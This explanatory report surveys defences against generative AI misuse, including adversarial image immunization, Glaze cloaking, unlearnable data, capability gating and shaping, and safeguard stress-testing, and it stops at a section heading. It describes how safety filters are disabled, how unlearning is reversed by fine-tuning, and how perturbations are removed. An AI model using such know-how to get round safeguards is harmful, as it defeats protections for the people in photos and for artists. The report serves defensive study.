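# Perceptual design and technical lock-in as defences against the misuse of AI systems

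## What the two defences are and who controls them after release

Generative AI systems write text, produce pictures and edit photographs on request, and some people use them to do harm. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. Its examples include fake nude images of real people, automated fraud and the design of new toxins. Courts and platforms deal with much of this misuse after it happens. Perceptual design and technical lock-in are meant to prevent it by building resistance into a photo, a model or a service in advance.

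Perceptual design means altering or marking an image so that AI systems handle it differently while people see almost no change. The alteration is often an adversarial perturbation, a small, calculated change to an input that strongly changes what a model does with it. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) presented an early example, PhotoGuard, which makes AI edits of a photo look unrealistic.

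Technical lock-in means building limits into a model, chip or service so that it resists harmful adaptation, or restricts itself when it detects misuse. Examples include "self-destructing" models, which adapt badly to a harmful task, and fallback, where a service passes a suspicious request to a weaker model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a glossary entry for the act these locks are meant to stop. It defines *misuse enablement* as getting round the technical restrictions that an AI system's owner has placed on its use.

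Neither "perceptual design" nor "technical lock-in" is a settled term. People who alter images mostly speak of immunization, cloaking or poisoning, and people who harden models speak of tamper resistance. "Lock-in" here has the plain mechanical sense of a lock on a thing. It is the more confusing of the two labels because it usually means dependence on a vendor that a customer cannot afford to leave or, in writing about the long-term future, the entrenchment of values. *Position*, a paper by Kim, Lee and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses "AI Lock-In" for a society that relies on AI so heavily that people lose the skills to do without it.

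### Who can still change anything after release

The devices differ in many ways, but the difference that matters most is who has any control left once the thing is out.

Salman and colleagues start from the case of a stranger who downloads a photo from a public profile and edits it with an off-the-shelf AI model. The photo's owner can't control which software the stranger uses or update the copy, and may never learn of the edit. Any protection has to be in the pixels when the photo is uploaded, and it has to work against tools that nobody has built yet.

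The publisher of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, has hardly any more control after release. Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion came with a safety filter, and Anderljung and Hazell report that users could disable it with trivial effort. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual misusers, but copies survive elsewhere. The publisher can issue a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. The freedom to copy and modify a model also makes open weights valuable: researchers can study the model, hospitals can run it without sending data to anyone, and small teams can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect.

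With a hosted service, by contrast, the weights stay on the provider's machines and users only send requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical provider that screens every request and answer, checks identities, suspends and then bans accounts that keep sending suspicious requests, and retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly found ways around them. Real providers have taken some steps in this direction. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the protections on new models in 2025, after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

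Even so, the provider keeps nearly all control, but not all of it. A rival can train a smaller model on the hosted model's outputs. Thieves could also steal the weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Some providers deliberately give up a little control by letting customers retrain a hosted model. Suppliers can try to keep control of models and chips they hand over by making them run only with permission.

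### Parameters, fine-tuning and the editing of pictures

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, with each layer passing numbers to the next. Every connection between units has a strength, called a weight or parameter, and these weights store what the model has learned. *VIBE* (2026), a paper on compact image editors, reports that recent open image editors have 6 to 20 billion parameters. During training, the model makes a prediction about an example, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This process repeats across billions or trillions of examples. Developing a leading general-purpose system this way costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

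Fine-tuning continues training from the finished weights, using a small new dataset. It costs far less than training a model from scratch, and most of the trouble with open weights comes from that difference, because someone who could never have built a capable model can still change how one behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples.

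The first image editors that defenders tried to disrupt were latent diffusion models. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design, which has three parts.

- The encoder E compresses a picture x into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent z = E(x). At a downsampling factor of 8, one of several that Rombach and colleagues tried, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. Little of visible importance goes missing, since most of the bits in a digital image record detail that people do not perceive.
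- The denoiser ε_θ is a network that removes noise. During training, software adds random noise ε to a latent in steps, and the network learns to predict that noise by minimising the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t)‖², where z_t is the latent after t steps. Run backwards from pure noise, with a text prompt steering each step, the denoiser arrives at the latent of a new picture.
- The decoder D turns the finished latent back into pixels.

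To edit an existing photo, the software starts from that photo's latent instead of random numbers, and it can freeze the regions the user wants to keep. Salman and colleagues show a photo of two men watching tennis that was edited to place them at a wedding, with only their heads held fixed.

The denoiser receives the photo only through the encoder. *MIRAGE* (2026), a paper on protecting photos against commercial editors, writes the editor as f(x) = g(E(x)), where x is the photo, E is the encoder and g is everything after it. Many defenders have targeted E because, if a change too small for people to notice alters E(x) a lot, g works from a wrong representation of the photo.

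Image editors have since moved to newer architectures, a change that the survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) dates from 2023. These architectures include diffusion transformers, which replace the older denoising network with the kind used in language models. The newer editors often still use an encoder. In those that *Instruction-Based Video Editing by Repurposing an Image Editing Model* (2026) describes, an encoder compresses the source picture, and the denoiser reads the result alongside its noisy draft of the edit.

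The last component is the safety classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests or outputs and flags those that look harmful. It can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless item that it flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it misses. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a related classifier, which searches training data for hazardous biology, has 98% recall (the share of hazardous items that it catches) and 44% precision (the share of its flags that are correct). For every 100 hazardous documents, it therefore catches 98, misses 2, and throws out about 125 harmless ones. Changing the threshold for flagging reduces one kind of error but increases the other. According to Anderljung and Hazell, filters on image prompts had serious problems with both in 2023. They could pass an indirect description of a violent scene and might block a prompt about a swimmer's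 "breast stroke".

### Gating a capability and shaping it

Developers can keep a capability from people who would misuse it by gating it or by shaping the model. Gating leaves the capability in the weights but restricts access to it, for example with a classifier, an identity check or training that makes the model refuse. Shaping prevents the model from learning the capability or removes it through further training.

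According to *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), gates such as refusal training, output filters and classifiers restrict what comes out but "leave the underlying capability intact", so a determined user may still draw it out. The term has a stricter sense in work on AI agents. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) uses "gating" only for taking a tool away from an agent altogether, which makes misuse of that tool impossible while it is absent, and treats refusals as mere persuasion. Gates therefore vary widely in strength, and a trained refusal is among the weaker ones.

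The term "capability shaping" comes from Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for something dangerous, removed it from the training text one token (word fragment) at a time, and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the rest. The largest filtered model did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model would with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents instead gave a factor of only about 30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the token-filtered model scored near chance, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Because medicine is a proxy and these models are small, the figure of 7,000 should not be assumed to hold for bioweapons or frontier systems. The more interesting result is probably that filtering became more effective as the models grew.

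Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", the usual name for removing a capability after training. Filtering the training data so that the model never learns the capability holds up better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by more than 100 contributors with Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev as lead writers, calls such data curation the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from a released model. It adds that nobody yet knows for which kinds of capability the method works.

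Roland and colleagues developed a training method that falls between gating and shaping. It directs what a model learns about a subject such as virology into a separate module, and deleting the module removes most of that knowledge. In a test with an 800-million-parameter model and four specialist subjects, the method nearly matched training separate models on filtered data, and it needed one training run instead of five. Whether it counts as gating or shaping depends on who holds the module. It is gating if a provider keeps the module and switches it on for vetted customers, and shaping if a publisher deletes the module before releasing the weights.

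A gate needs someone to enforce it, so gates suit hosted services and do little for open weights. The owner of a photo cannot gate or shape the editor that a stranger will use on it, and can only change the photo itself.

### The misuse chain and the misuse-use trade-off

Anderljung and Hazell place all such measures on what they call the Misuse Chain. Before misuse can cause harm, someone must have the necessary capabilities, both AI and non-AI. Someone designing toxins, for example, needs ingredients as well as a model. The misuse then causes harm, and others may respond to it. Society can intervene at each point. With sexual deepfakes, a company can keep its image generator from producing sexual imagery, a platform can find the pictures and stop them spreading, and a court can punish the maker. Measures at one point can also help at another. An invisible watermark in a generator's output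 lets platforms recognise a picture later, although it doesn't prevent anyone from making one.

Most of perceptual design and technical lock-in acts on capabilities, at the start of the chain. Anderljung and Hazell would generally prefer action further along, because people who step in later know more about what a user actually did. A model has little to go on when someone asks how to break into a network, and the person may be a burglar or the network's own security staff. Nearly every early restriction therefore costs some legitimate use, and this is the misuse-use trade-off. Two ratios go into it:

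- Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

The product of the Value Ratio and the Targetedness Ratio is the harm averted for each unit of legitimate value lost. (One sentence in the paper inverts the Targetedness Ratio; this report follows the paper's equation.) Suppose a service has one misuse for every 1,000 legitimate uses, and a misuse does 500 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. The Value Ratio is then 0.5. A filter that fully blocks 90% of misuses and 2% of legitimate uses has a Targetedness Ratio of 45, so it averts 22.5 units of harm for each unit of value it destroys. If a cruder filter blocks the same misuses but also 60% of legitimate uses, the product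 falls to 0.75, and the service would do better without it. Nobody has good numbers for most of these terms, least of all for the harm of rare disasters. The calculation also leaves out lost privacy and running costs.

Anderljung and Hazell still think that restricting capabilities is sometimes right. The case for it is strongest when the harm is very large, when measures later in the chain are weak, or when the restriction barely affects legitimate users.

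### What it can mean for a defence to work

Claims that one of these defences "works", or has failed, often rest on different standards. At least four are in use.

Prevention means that the misuse does not happen, which few of the techniques here can guarantee. Salman and colleagues give up on it from the start, arguing that people could fake photos with Photoshop long before diffusion models and still can.

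They aim to make a convincing fake take skill or money again. Clymer and colleagues show how a provider might measure how hard its safeguards are to defeat. The provider pays testers to try to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards and records how long they need. It then compares those times with an estimate of how long a novice, meaning someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, would keep trying. Whether a safeguard is strong enough depends on the attacker. One that takes an evening to defeat may be enough against a spiteful acquaintance, but is worth little against someone who defeats it once and sells the method.

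Delaying misuse helps only if the defender can use the time. A hosted provider can use an extra week to fix a vulnerability, and in Clymer and colleagues' example, the hypothetical provider has to respond before the risk passes a set limit. The owner of a photo can't use the extra week, because they can't change the copy a stranger already has.

Deterrence works on people who could succeed but fear the consequences. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that watermarks and other ways of tracing AI output can deter misuse by making it less anonymous, though they cannot prevent it. Anderljung and Hazell's shorter essay, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, also counts deterrence among the aims of punishing misusers. Deterrence requires would-be misusers to know that someone may trace them. This is in tension with a point in Anderljung and Hazell's longer paper, that detection often works best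 when its details, and sometimes its existence, stay secret, since drivers, for example, slow down only near the speed cameras they know about.

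## Images altered to make AI editing fail

Image immunization means adding an adversarial perturbation to an image so that AI editing fails. The owner has to do this without knowing what edit a stranger will ask for. Glaze and similar tools use perturbations to stop a model from learning an artist's style, whereas an immunized photo has to disrupt a model that is already trained.

Defenders usually treat the search for a perturbation as an optimisation problem. Let x be the photo, with every pixel value scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let E be the editor's encoder, and let z* be the latent of something useless to a forger, such as a plain grey picture. The defender looks for the perturbation d that

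minimises ‖E(x + d) − z*‖², with |dᵢ| ≤ e for every pixel value i,

and publishes x + d in place of x. The bound e is there to keep the change hard to see. Researchers write it as a fraction of 255, because each colour value in an ordinary digital picture runs from 0 to 255. At e = 16/255, no value moves by more than 16 steps, about 6% of the range.

To solve this, the defender's software has to work out how each pixel affects the output of E, which requires E's weights. The defender does not know which model a misuser will run, so they compute d on a surrogate model, usually an open-weight one. The defence then depends on transfer, the degree to which a perturbation computed on one model also works on another.

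### Why tiny changes work and why they transfer badly

A perturbation that barely changes each pixel can still change an encoder's output substantially, because the small effects add up. Suppose a toy encoder turns 10,000 pixels into a single number using a weighted sum, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each weight is randomly either +0.01 or −0.01. The defender raises every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.03 and lowers every other pixel by 0.03, which is about 8 steps out of 255 and which few people would notice. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003 to the output, so all 10,000 together raise it by 3.

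By comparison, the pixels of an unrelated photo might typically differ from the first photo's by 0.3. Some of those differences raise the output and others lower it, so they mostly cancel, and the output moves by only about 0.3. The nearly invisible change moves it ten times as far.

The same shifts have much less effect on a second encoder whose weights have the same size but unrelated signs. About half the shifts push the output up and half push it down, so the 10,000 terms typically sum to √10,000 × 0.0003 = 0.03. This is a hundred times less than before and no more than random noise would produce. How well a perturbation transfers depends on how much the two models have in common, and most real pairs fall somewhere between these two cases. If the second encoder shared 60% of its signs with the first, the output would move by (0.6 − 0.4) × 3 = 0.6.

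Real encoders aren't linear, so the best direction to adjust each pixel depends on the rest of the picture and changes as the pixels change. The defender therefore has to find it in many small steps.

### PhotoGuard's two versions

PhotoGuard, the method of Salman and colleagues, comes in two versions. The simpler one attacks only the encoder:

1. Encode a grey picture to get z*, and start with d = 0.
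2. Encode x + d and measure its squared distance from z*.
3. Work out, for each pixel value, which direction of change would shrink that distance.
4. Move every pixel value by 2/255 in that direction, and trim any total change that exceeds 16/255.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until they have run 200 times.

The editor then starts from a latent similar to that of a grey picture, and its output has little to do with the photo. However, it still follows the text prompt. When Salman and colleagues asked for "two men in a wedding", the editor drew two men in wedding suits, though with visible flaws.

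PhotoGuard's more powerful version attacks the whole diffusion process. It replaces the encoder E with the complete editor f, and z* with a useless target picture x*, and minimises ‖f(x + d) − x*‖². Each optimisation step runs an edit, compares the result with x* and traces the error back through the denoising steps to the pixels. Tracing it through all of them exceeded the memory of a 40-gigabyte GPU (graphics processor), so Salman and colleagues traced it through only a few. This was enough to remove the wedding suits from the output.

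They tested both versions on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 60 edits, mainly to measure how far an edit of the immunized photo differed from the same edit of the original. The two edits had a structural similarity score (SSIM, where 1 means identical) of 0.58 with the encoder version and 0.50 with the diffusion version, compared with 0.75 for random noise of the same strength. For each photo, they first searched for a random starting point that produced a realistic edit of the original, then reused it on the immunized copy. This isolates the effect of the perturbation, but it doesn't cover the case where a user generates twenty versions and keeps the best.

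Reported computing times vary widely. *DiffVax* (Ozden, Kara and colleagues, 2024) reports 207 seconds per photo for the encoder version and 912 for the diffusion version. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 100 steps took 8 and 212 seconds respectively on a GPU, but about 5 and 45 minutes on an ordinary processor. Even 8 seconds per photo is a lot for a platform that receives millions of photos a day.

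Salman and colleagues also note that ordinary image processing can remove the perturbation and that it is not guaranteed to work on future models. To address the second problem, they propose a policy under which developers would offer an immunization service and train each new model to fail on perturbations already in circulation. This would give the photo's owner control that a perturbation alone cannot provide. However, it would need the cooperation of every relevant developer, and a user could still retrain an open-weight model so that it no longer fails on the perturbations.

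### Cutting the cost and surviving compression

DiffVax, which Ozden and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, replaces the separate search for each photo's perturbation with a trained network that generates it in one pass. During training, an AI editor alters the perturbed photo, and the network is penalised for visible change to the protected area and for anything other than black in the area the editor filled in. Training took about 22 hours on one GPU, and the trained network needs 0.07 seconds per photo, including photos outside its training set.

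DiffVax's speed came with little loss of protection. On new photos, it made edits differ from the normal edit about as much as PhotoGuard's diffusion version did (SSIM 0.526 against 0.523). The edits also matched the prompt less well, scoring 24.2 on CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture fits a text, compared with 29.3 for PhotoGuard and 31.6 for random noise. Ozden and colleagues also asked 67 people to rank edits from the worst match with the prompt to the best. DiffVax had an average rank of 1.64, compared with 2.63 for PhotoGuard's diffusion version and 3.74 for random noise.

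DiffVax's advantage over PhotoGuard is larger after JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploaded photos. PhotoGuard's CLIP score rose to 32.5, no better than random noise, while DiffVax's rose only to 26.1. JPEG saves space mainly by discarding fine detail, which PhotoGuard's perturbation largely consists of. The DiffVax network learned to make smoother, broader changes. DiffVax still has trouble with scenes of many small objects (in one failure, the editor turned a group of birds into parrots), and it can fail when a user edits around a much smaller area than the one it protected. Its perturbation is sometimes visible in smooth parts of a photo.

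*DCT-Shield* (2025) accounts for JPEG compression when searching for an alteration. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block by the strength of 64 patterns, from coarse to fine, and rounds each strength to a fixed step. The rounding erases changes too small to move a value to the next step. DCT-Shield therefore changes the rounded values by up to one step each, searching for the combination that shrinks the encoder's output towards zero. It needs only the encoder and assumes nothing about the prompt or the denoiser.

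On 150 test images, DCT-Shield and PhotoGuard changed the results of editing by about the same amount. Compared with edits of the unprotected photos, edits of the protected ones scored 0.684 for DCT-Shield and 0.679 for PhotoGuard on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference on which higher means more different. DCT-Shield's photos looked more like the originals, however. In one example, a photo of a cat, its protection also held at JPEG quality settings from 95 down to 65, while most rival methods failed at the lower settings. Stronger compression uses bigger rounding steps, so the protection must fail at some setting. A variant that changes only brightness is meant for heavy compression.

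Lee and colleagues compute a single pattern that anyone can add to any photo without a GPU or a neural network. They trained it on 10,000 captioned pictures so that the denoiser would respond to every perturbed picture as if it showed a chosen subject, such as a tiger, and would respond less to what the picture really shows. The pattern did about as well as patterns fitted to each photo, although universal patterns are usually much weaker in image classification. On real photos, it scored 0.609 on LPIPS with a perturbation bound of 10/255, while PhotoGuard, with a bound of 16/255, scored 0.605 for its encoder version and 0.544 for its diffusion version.

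The drawback of a pattern that everyone shares is that anyone who works it out has worked it out for every photo that carries it. Lee and colleagues reply that training can produce many different patterns, even for the same subject. That helps if a platform issues many patterns, but each one needs its own training run.

### What counts as a failed edit

Nearly all the scores so far measure how much immunizing a photo changes the edited result. The researcher edits the original and the immunized photo with the same instruction and treats a large difference between the results as strong protection. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* that this measures the wrong thing, because two very different results can both be valid edits for the same instruction.

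The best example is the instruction "make her a witch". On the unprotected photo, the editor gave the woman heavy witch make-up. On photos immunized with PhotoGuard's diffusion version, and with a method that disturbs the link between text and image, it gave her features such as a pointed hat. Both methods scored well because these edits looked different from the edit of the unprotected photo, but they still turned the woman into a witch, as the user had asked.

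The DiffVax results support the criticism. Random noise doesn't protect anyone, yet on new photos it lowered SSIM to 0.585, most of the way to DiffVax's 0.526, so most of the drop in SSIM can't be protection. CLIP scores are more relevant because they compare the picture with the text, but they are unreliable on details. Dong and colleagues give an example in which the description includes a crown, and the unedited photo scores higher than a correct edit that shows the person wearing one.

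One proposed test is whether the immunization defeated the user's purpose. It succeeds if the edited image does not carry out the instruction, or is too degraded for the user to use. Two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge each edit, and the immunization counts as a success only if both agree that it succeeded. The share of successes is called the Immunization Success Rate. On a sample of 150 edits, the AI verdicts matched those of human evaluators 74% of the time, while the humans matched one another 76% of the time. This suggests that the AI judges are about as good as people at the task. Because two people disagree on roughly one edit in four, a gap of a few points between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

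By this standard, PhotoGuard's encoder version defeated 63% of edits on Stable Diffusion 3 and its diffusion version defeated 67%. Dong and colleagues' method, which disturbs the features inside the denoiser, defeated 79%. The rates fell to 54%, 48% and 65% respectively for editing instructions that the defender had not used to compute the perturbation.

Those falls probably happened partly because the new instructions were harder to block, and not only because the protection failed to generalise. PhotoGuard's encoder version uses no instruction when it computes a perturbation, so every instruction is equally new to it. Its figure still fell, including from 75% to 51% on another editor, InstructPix2Pix.

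A larger gap in the evidence is that the results tables have no row for unprotected photos, which editors also often fail to edit. In *Copying As Defense*, Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026) tested two newer editors on unprotected photos and found that 81.4% of edits succeeded, so nearly one in five failed. The failure rate may be higher or lower for the editors that Dong and colleagues used. Without that rate, nobody can say how many of the 63% of edits that PhotoGuard "defeated" would have failed anyway.

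Other researchers have nonetheless begun to adopt the success rate, which is an improvement on measuring difference alone. *SPIN* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 90% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 94% on InstructPix2Pix, and 85% and 91% with new instructions, at a bound of only 8/255. Its method avoids PhotoGuard's memory problem by estimating the finished edit in a single jump from an early denoising step and averaging over several random ways the edit might continue. The study used different photos and different AI judges from Dong and colleagues, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

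### An ugly edit can still humiliate

Suppose a man takes a photo of his former partner and asks an AI editor to show her lying drunk in the street. She had immunized the photo against AI editing, so the street comes out blurred and the body misshapen, but the face is still hers. He posts the picture anyway, and people who know her recognise her.

Measures of difference would show strong protection here because the picture looks nothing like the normal edit. The Immunization Success Rate would probably also record a success because the picture is badly degraded. Dong and colleagues assume that a misuser wants an image that is correct and clean. That is reasonable for someone forging a news photo or a document, since an ugly forgery is unlikely to convince people. But a man who wants to humiliate a woman needs only a picture in which people can recognise her.

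Even when the perturbation works well, the edited image can still show a person's real face. In the wedding example, the editor redrew everything except the two men's heads, so their faces stayed intact regardless of damage to the rest of the picture. Damage to the suits and background makes the fake obvious, so fewer people will believe it and some won't pass it on, but this falls far short of preventing the harm.

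When Dong and colleagues asked one AI editor to make a woman look like a zombie, their perturbation caused it to draw an empty hallway, which harms nobody. A similar request to another editor produced a badly degraded picture of a man, which may still hurt him. Both results count equally towards the success rate, so it would help to report them separately.

The rate can also be wrong in the other direction. If the editor follows the instruction perfectly but draws a different person, the judges may well record a failed immunization, even though the photo's owner no longer appears in the picture. Abdel Magid and colleagues handle this case better by counting protection as successful when the edit fails to make the requested change to the person in the photo.

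Their method also aims for a better kind of failure, where the editor returns the original photo. It works on editors built from transformers, such as Flux Kontext. These editors process three groups of tokens (small units of text or image): the instruction, the original photo and the new picture in progress. At each step, every token of the new picture draws on the three groups in shares that add up to 1. An earlier defence, DeContext, reduces the photo's share. But the freed share goes to the instruction and the new picture, so the editor can still carry out the request with less reference to the photo.

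DeContext also averages over the whole picture, which works poorly for full-body photos. In one example, the face covered only 49 of 1,024 image tokens. A perturbation can do well on the average by affecting the background while leaving the face largely untouched.

Abdel Magid and colleagues do the opposite and push the photo's share of attention towards 1, separately for each token of the new picture. They first tested the idea without a perturbation, by changing the shares directly inside the model. When they forced all attention onto the photo in a few early layers, the editor reproduced the photo, and it returned a black square when given one. It still produced pictures that followed the instruction when they removed all attention to the photo. Their perturbation, based on this finding, reduced the success rate of edits from 81.4% to 24.0%, compared with 43.0% for DeContext.

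If the editing model returns a slightly blurred copy of the original, the defence has succeeded by every measure described here, and the person in the photo is no worse off. For personal photos, it is therefore better to make the model copy the original than to make it produce an ugly image. However, about a quarter of edits still succeeded, and the defender needs an editing model's weights to compute the perturbation.

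### Editors the defender has never tested

The toy example suggests that a perturbation will lose much of its strength on a model with different weights, and measurements by Dong and colleagues are consistent with this. They computed perturbations on one editor and tested them on the other. The table gives the Immunization Success Rate for each combination.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 3, same model | Stable Diffusion 3, computed on InstructPix2Pix | InstructPix2Pix, same model | InstructPix2Pix, computed on Stable Diffusion 3 |
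|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder version | 63% | 37% | 75% | 51% |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion version | 67% | 31% | 69% | 52% |
| Dong and colleagues' method | 79% | 49% | 83% | 62% |

The loss is between 17 and 36 percentage points. Some edits fail even without protection, so the perturbation loses a larger share of its effect than these figures suggest. Perturbations transfer more easily between closely related models. Ozden and colleagues computed perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested them on version 2, where DiffVax kept part of its effect (a CLIP score of 27.7) and PhotoGuard's diffusion version kept almost none (32.0).

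*Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents TDAE, an add-on for existing methods that is meant to improve transfer. Ordinary optimisation can produce a perturbation that works very well on the surrogate but stops working if anything changes slightly. TDAE penalises such perturbations and favours ones whose effect stays steady under small changes, in the hope that they will also work on other models. It also periodically adjusts the internal representation of the editing instruction until the edit works again, then improves the perturbation against the adjusted instruction.

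TDAE's gains are modest. For perturbations computed on InstructPix2Pix and tested on Stable Diffusion 3, it raised the LPIPS score of PhotoGuard's diffusion version from 0.245 to 0.275. Zhang and colleagues report only measures of difference, even though all four of them also signed the critique of those measures, so their figures don't show whether more edits failed. *MIRAGE* reports that TDAE and other earlier methods spoiled the edits of a Flux model running locally, but that commercial services still produced high-quality pictures, though these didn't always match the instruction.

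A more promising approach is to attack a component that several editors share. Many recent open editors pass the photo and the instruction through a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, and use its output to steer the denoiser. *DiE-VL* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) computes the perturbation using only this kind of model. The perturbation pushes the model's representations of both the photo and the instruction away from their normal values. To make the perturbation more durable, the software varies the instructions, image sizes and compression while computing it.

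Zhao and colleagues then tested the same protected photos on two editors, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit, with 200 editing tasks that the search had not used. The score for following instructions was 80.7% lower on Step1X-Edit and 71.6% lower on Qwen-Image-Edit than with the strongest rival method on each editor. The protected photos also looked closer to the originals than those of all four rivals, and the advantage held after compression and resizing.

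This is much better transfer than the earlier methods achieved, but Zhao and colleagues assume that the editors use the same vision-language model as the defender. In the toy example, this is like testing on a second encoder whose signs mostly match the first. An image's owner can match the model used by an open editor, whose components are public, but can only guess for a commercial editor whose maker doesn't disclose them. Abdel Magid and colleagues note that ordinary image processing, deliberate removal and new model designs still threaten any such perturbation. They add that a growing number of independent tests cast doubt on how much protection these methods give outside the conditions their inventors chose.

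## Images altered to spoil AI training

An AI edit starts from one photo, but in training a model learns a face, a style or the meaning of a word from many images. Someone trying to spoil the training must alter enough of those images, but usually controls only some of them. Cloaking alters images so that a model trained on them fails to learn a style or person. Poisoning alters them so that the model learns a wrong association and, for example, draws a cat when asked for a dog.

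The general idea is older than today's image generators. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, worked with classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. A classifier learns by correcting its errors, so a picture on which it makes no error teaches it nothing. Huang and colleagues therefore look for noise that lowers the error, the opposite of the usual adversarial perturbation. For pictures x with labels y, they solve

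min over θ of the average of [ min over d of L(f_θ(x + d), y) ], with |dᵢ| ≤ 8/255,

where f_θ is a classifier with weights θ, L is its error and d is the noise. The software trains the classifier for a few steps, adjusts the noise to shrink the remaining error, and repeats.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, accuracy on normal pictures fell from 95% to 20% when every training picture carried the noise. Guessing would give 10%. But accuracy was still 87% when 80% of the pictures carried the noise, and 93% when 40% did. A classifier trained on only the untouched fifth of the pictures scored 84%, so the altered pictures had taught the model almost nothing, as intended, but the untouched ones were enough to train it.

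The share of images that must be altered depends on what the owner wants to hide. When Huang and colleagues altered all the bird pictures and no others, the classifier failed on birds and learned the other nine categories normally. In a face recognition test, 50 people had all their photos altered and 10,525 had none altered. The system recognised the 50 only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for the rest. But a system that judges whether two photos show the same person still did well on the 50, because it had learned from everyone else's photos how to compare faces.

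*A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) lists versions of the technique for medical images, music, text and graphs. The effect may not last. In Huang and colleagues' own tests, a training method designed to resist small perturbations kept the model's accuracy at 79%. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) argues that such data can be made learnable again.

### Glaze and the copying of a style

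Someone can imitate an illustrator's style by downloading about 20 of the illustrator's works and fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on them, which takes under 20 minutes on a cheap GPU. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool to counter this, developed at the University of Chicago with professional artists.

Earlier cloaks changed everything a model registers about a picture, including its objects and layout, which wasted most of the permitted change. An artist only needs to hide the style, but nobody can define style mathematically. Glaze avoids the problem by comparing two versions of the same picture:

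1. It chooses a distant style T. The software averages the features of the artist's works, measures how far other styles lie from that average, and picks one at random from between the 50th and 75th percentiles of distance.
2. An image model repaints the artwork x in style T. The result, Ω(x, T), shows the same scene in, say, the manner of Van Gogh.
3. The software searches for the cloak d that minimises ‖Φ(x + d) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖² + α · max(LPIPS − p, 0). Here Φ extracts a picture's features, LPIPS is the visible difference between x and x + d, and α sets how heavily the search penalises any difference above the limit p.
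4. The artist posts x + d. A model fine-tuned on such pictures links the artist's name to a blend of the real style and T.

Both versions show the same scene and differ mainly in style, so the cloak concentrates on style. A partial shift can be enough, because a realist portrait with traces of thick Van Gogh brushwork is a poor forgery. A face recogniser, by contrast, still identifies the right person when its confidence drops slightly.

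Shan and colleagues asked artists to judge the results, since whether an imitation succeeds is partly a matter of taste. Of the 1,156 artists in their main survey, more than 92% were willing to post cloaked work at p = 0.05, and almost a third would accept p = 0.2, where the changes are plainly visible. The researchers also fine-tuned models on works by 4 living and 195 historical artists. For a sample of these artists, they showed raters four imitations beside four originals. Raters judged the protection successful in fewer than 5% of ratings when there was no cloak, compared with 93% to 94% with Glaze. The figure stayed above 90% when Glaze and the imitator used different feature extractors, and was 87.2% when only a quarter of the training images were cloaked.

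That last result is surprising given that the unlearnable examples had almost no effect on overall accuracy at 40%. One likely reason is that unlearnable noise only withholds information, while a cloak adds wrong information that the generator mixes in. The rating method probably also raised the figure. Artists counted an ugly imitation as successful protection, so the 87.2% may include cases in which the model captured the style. They also saw four pictures at a time, whereas an imitator can generate hundreds and keep the best.

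Glaze protects established artists less because years of their unprotected work are already in circulation. The Glaze Project warns that the tool does little or nothing for styles that base models can already imitate, and that it isn't a permanent solution. The project's site lists two known attacks, and the team changed Glaze in version 2.1 to resist the one published in June 2024.

### Anti-DreamBooth and photos of one person

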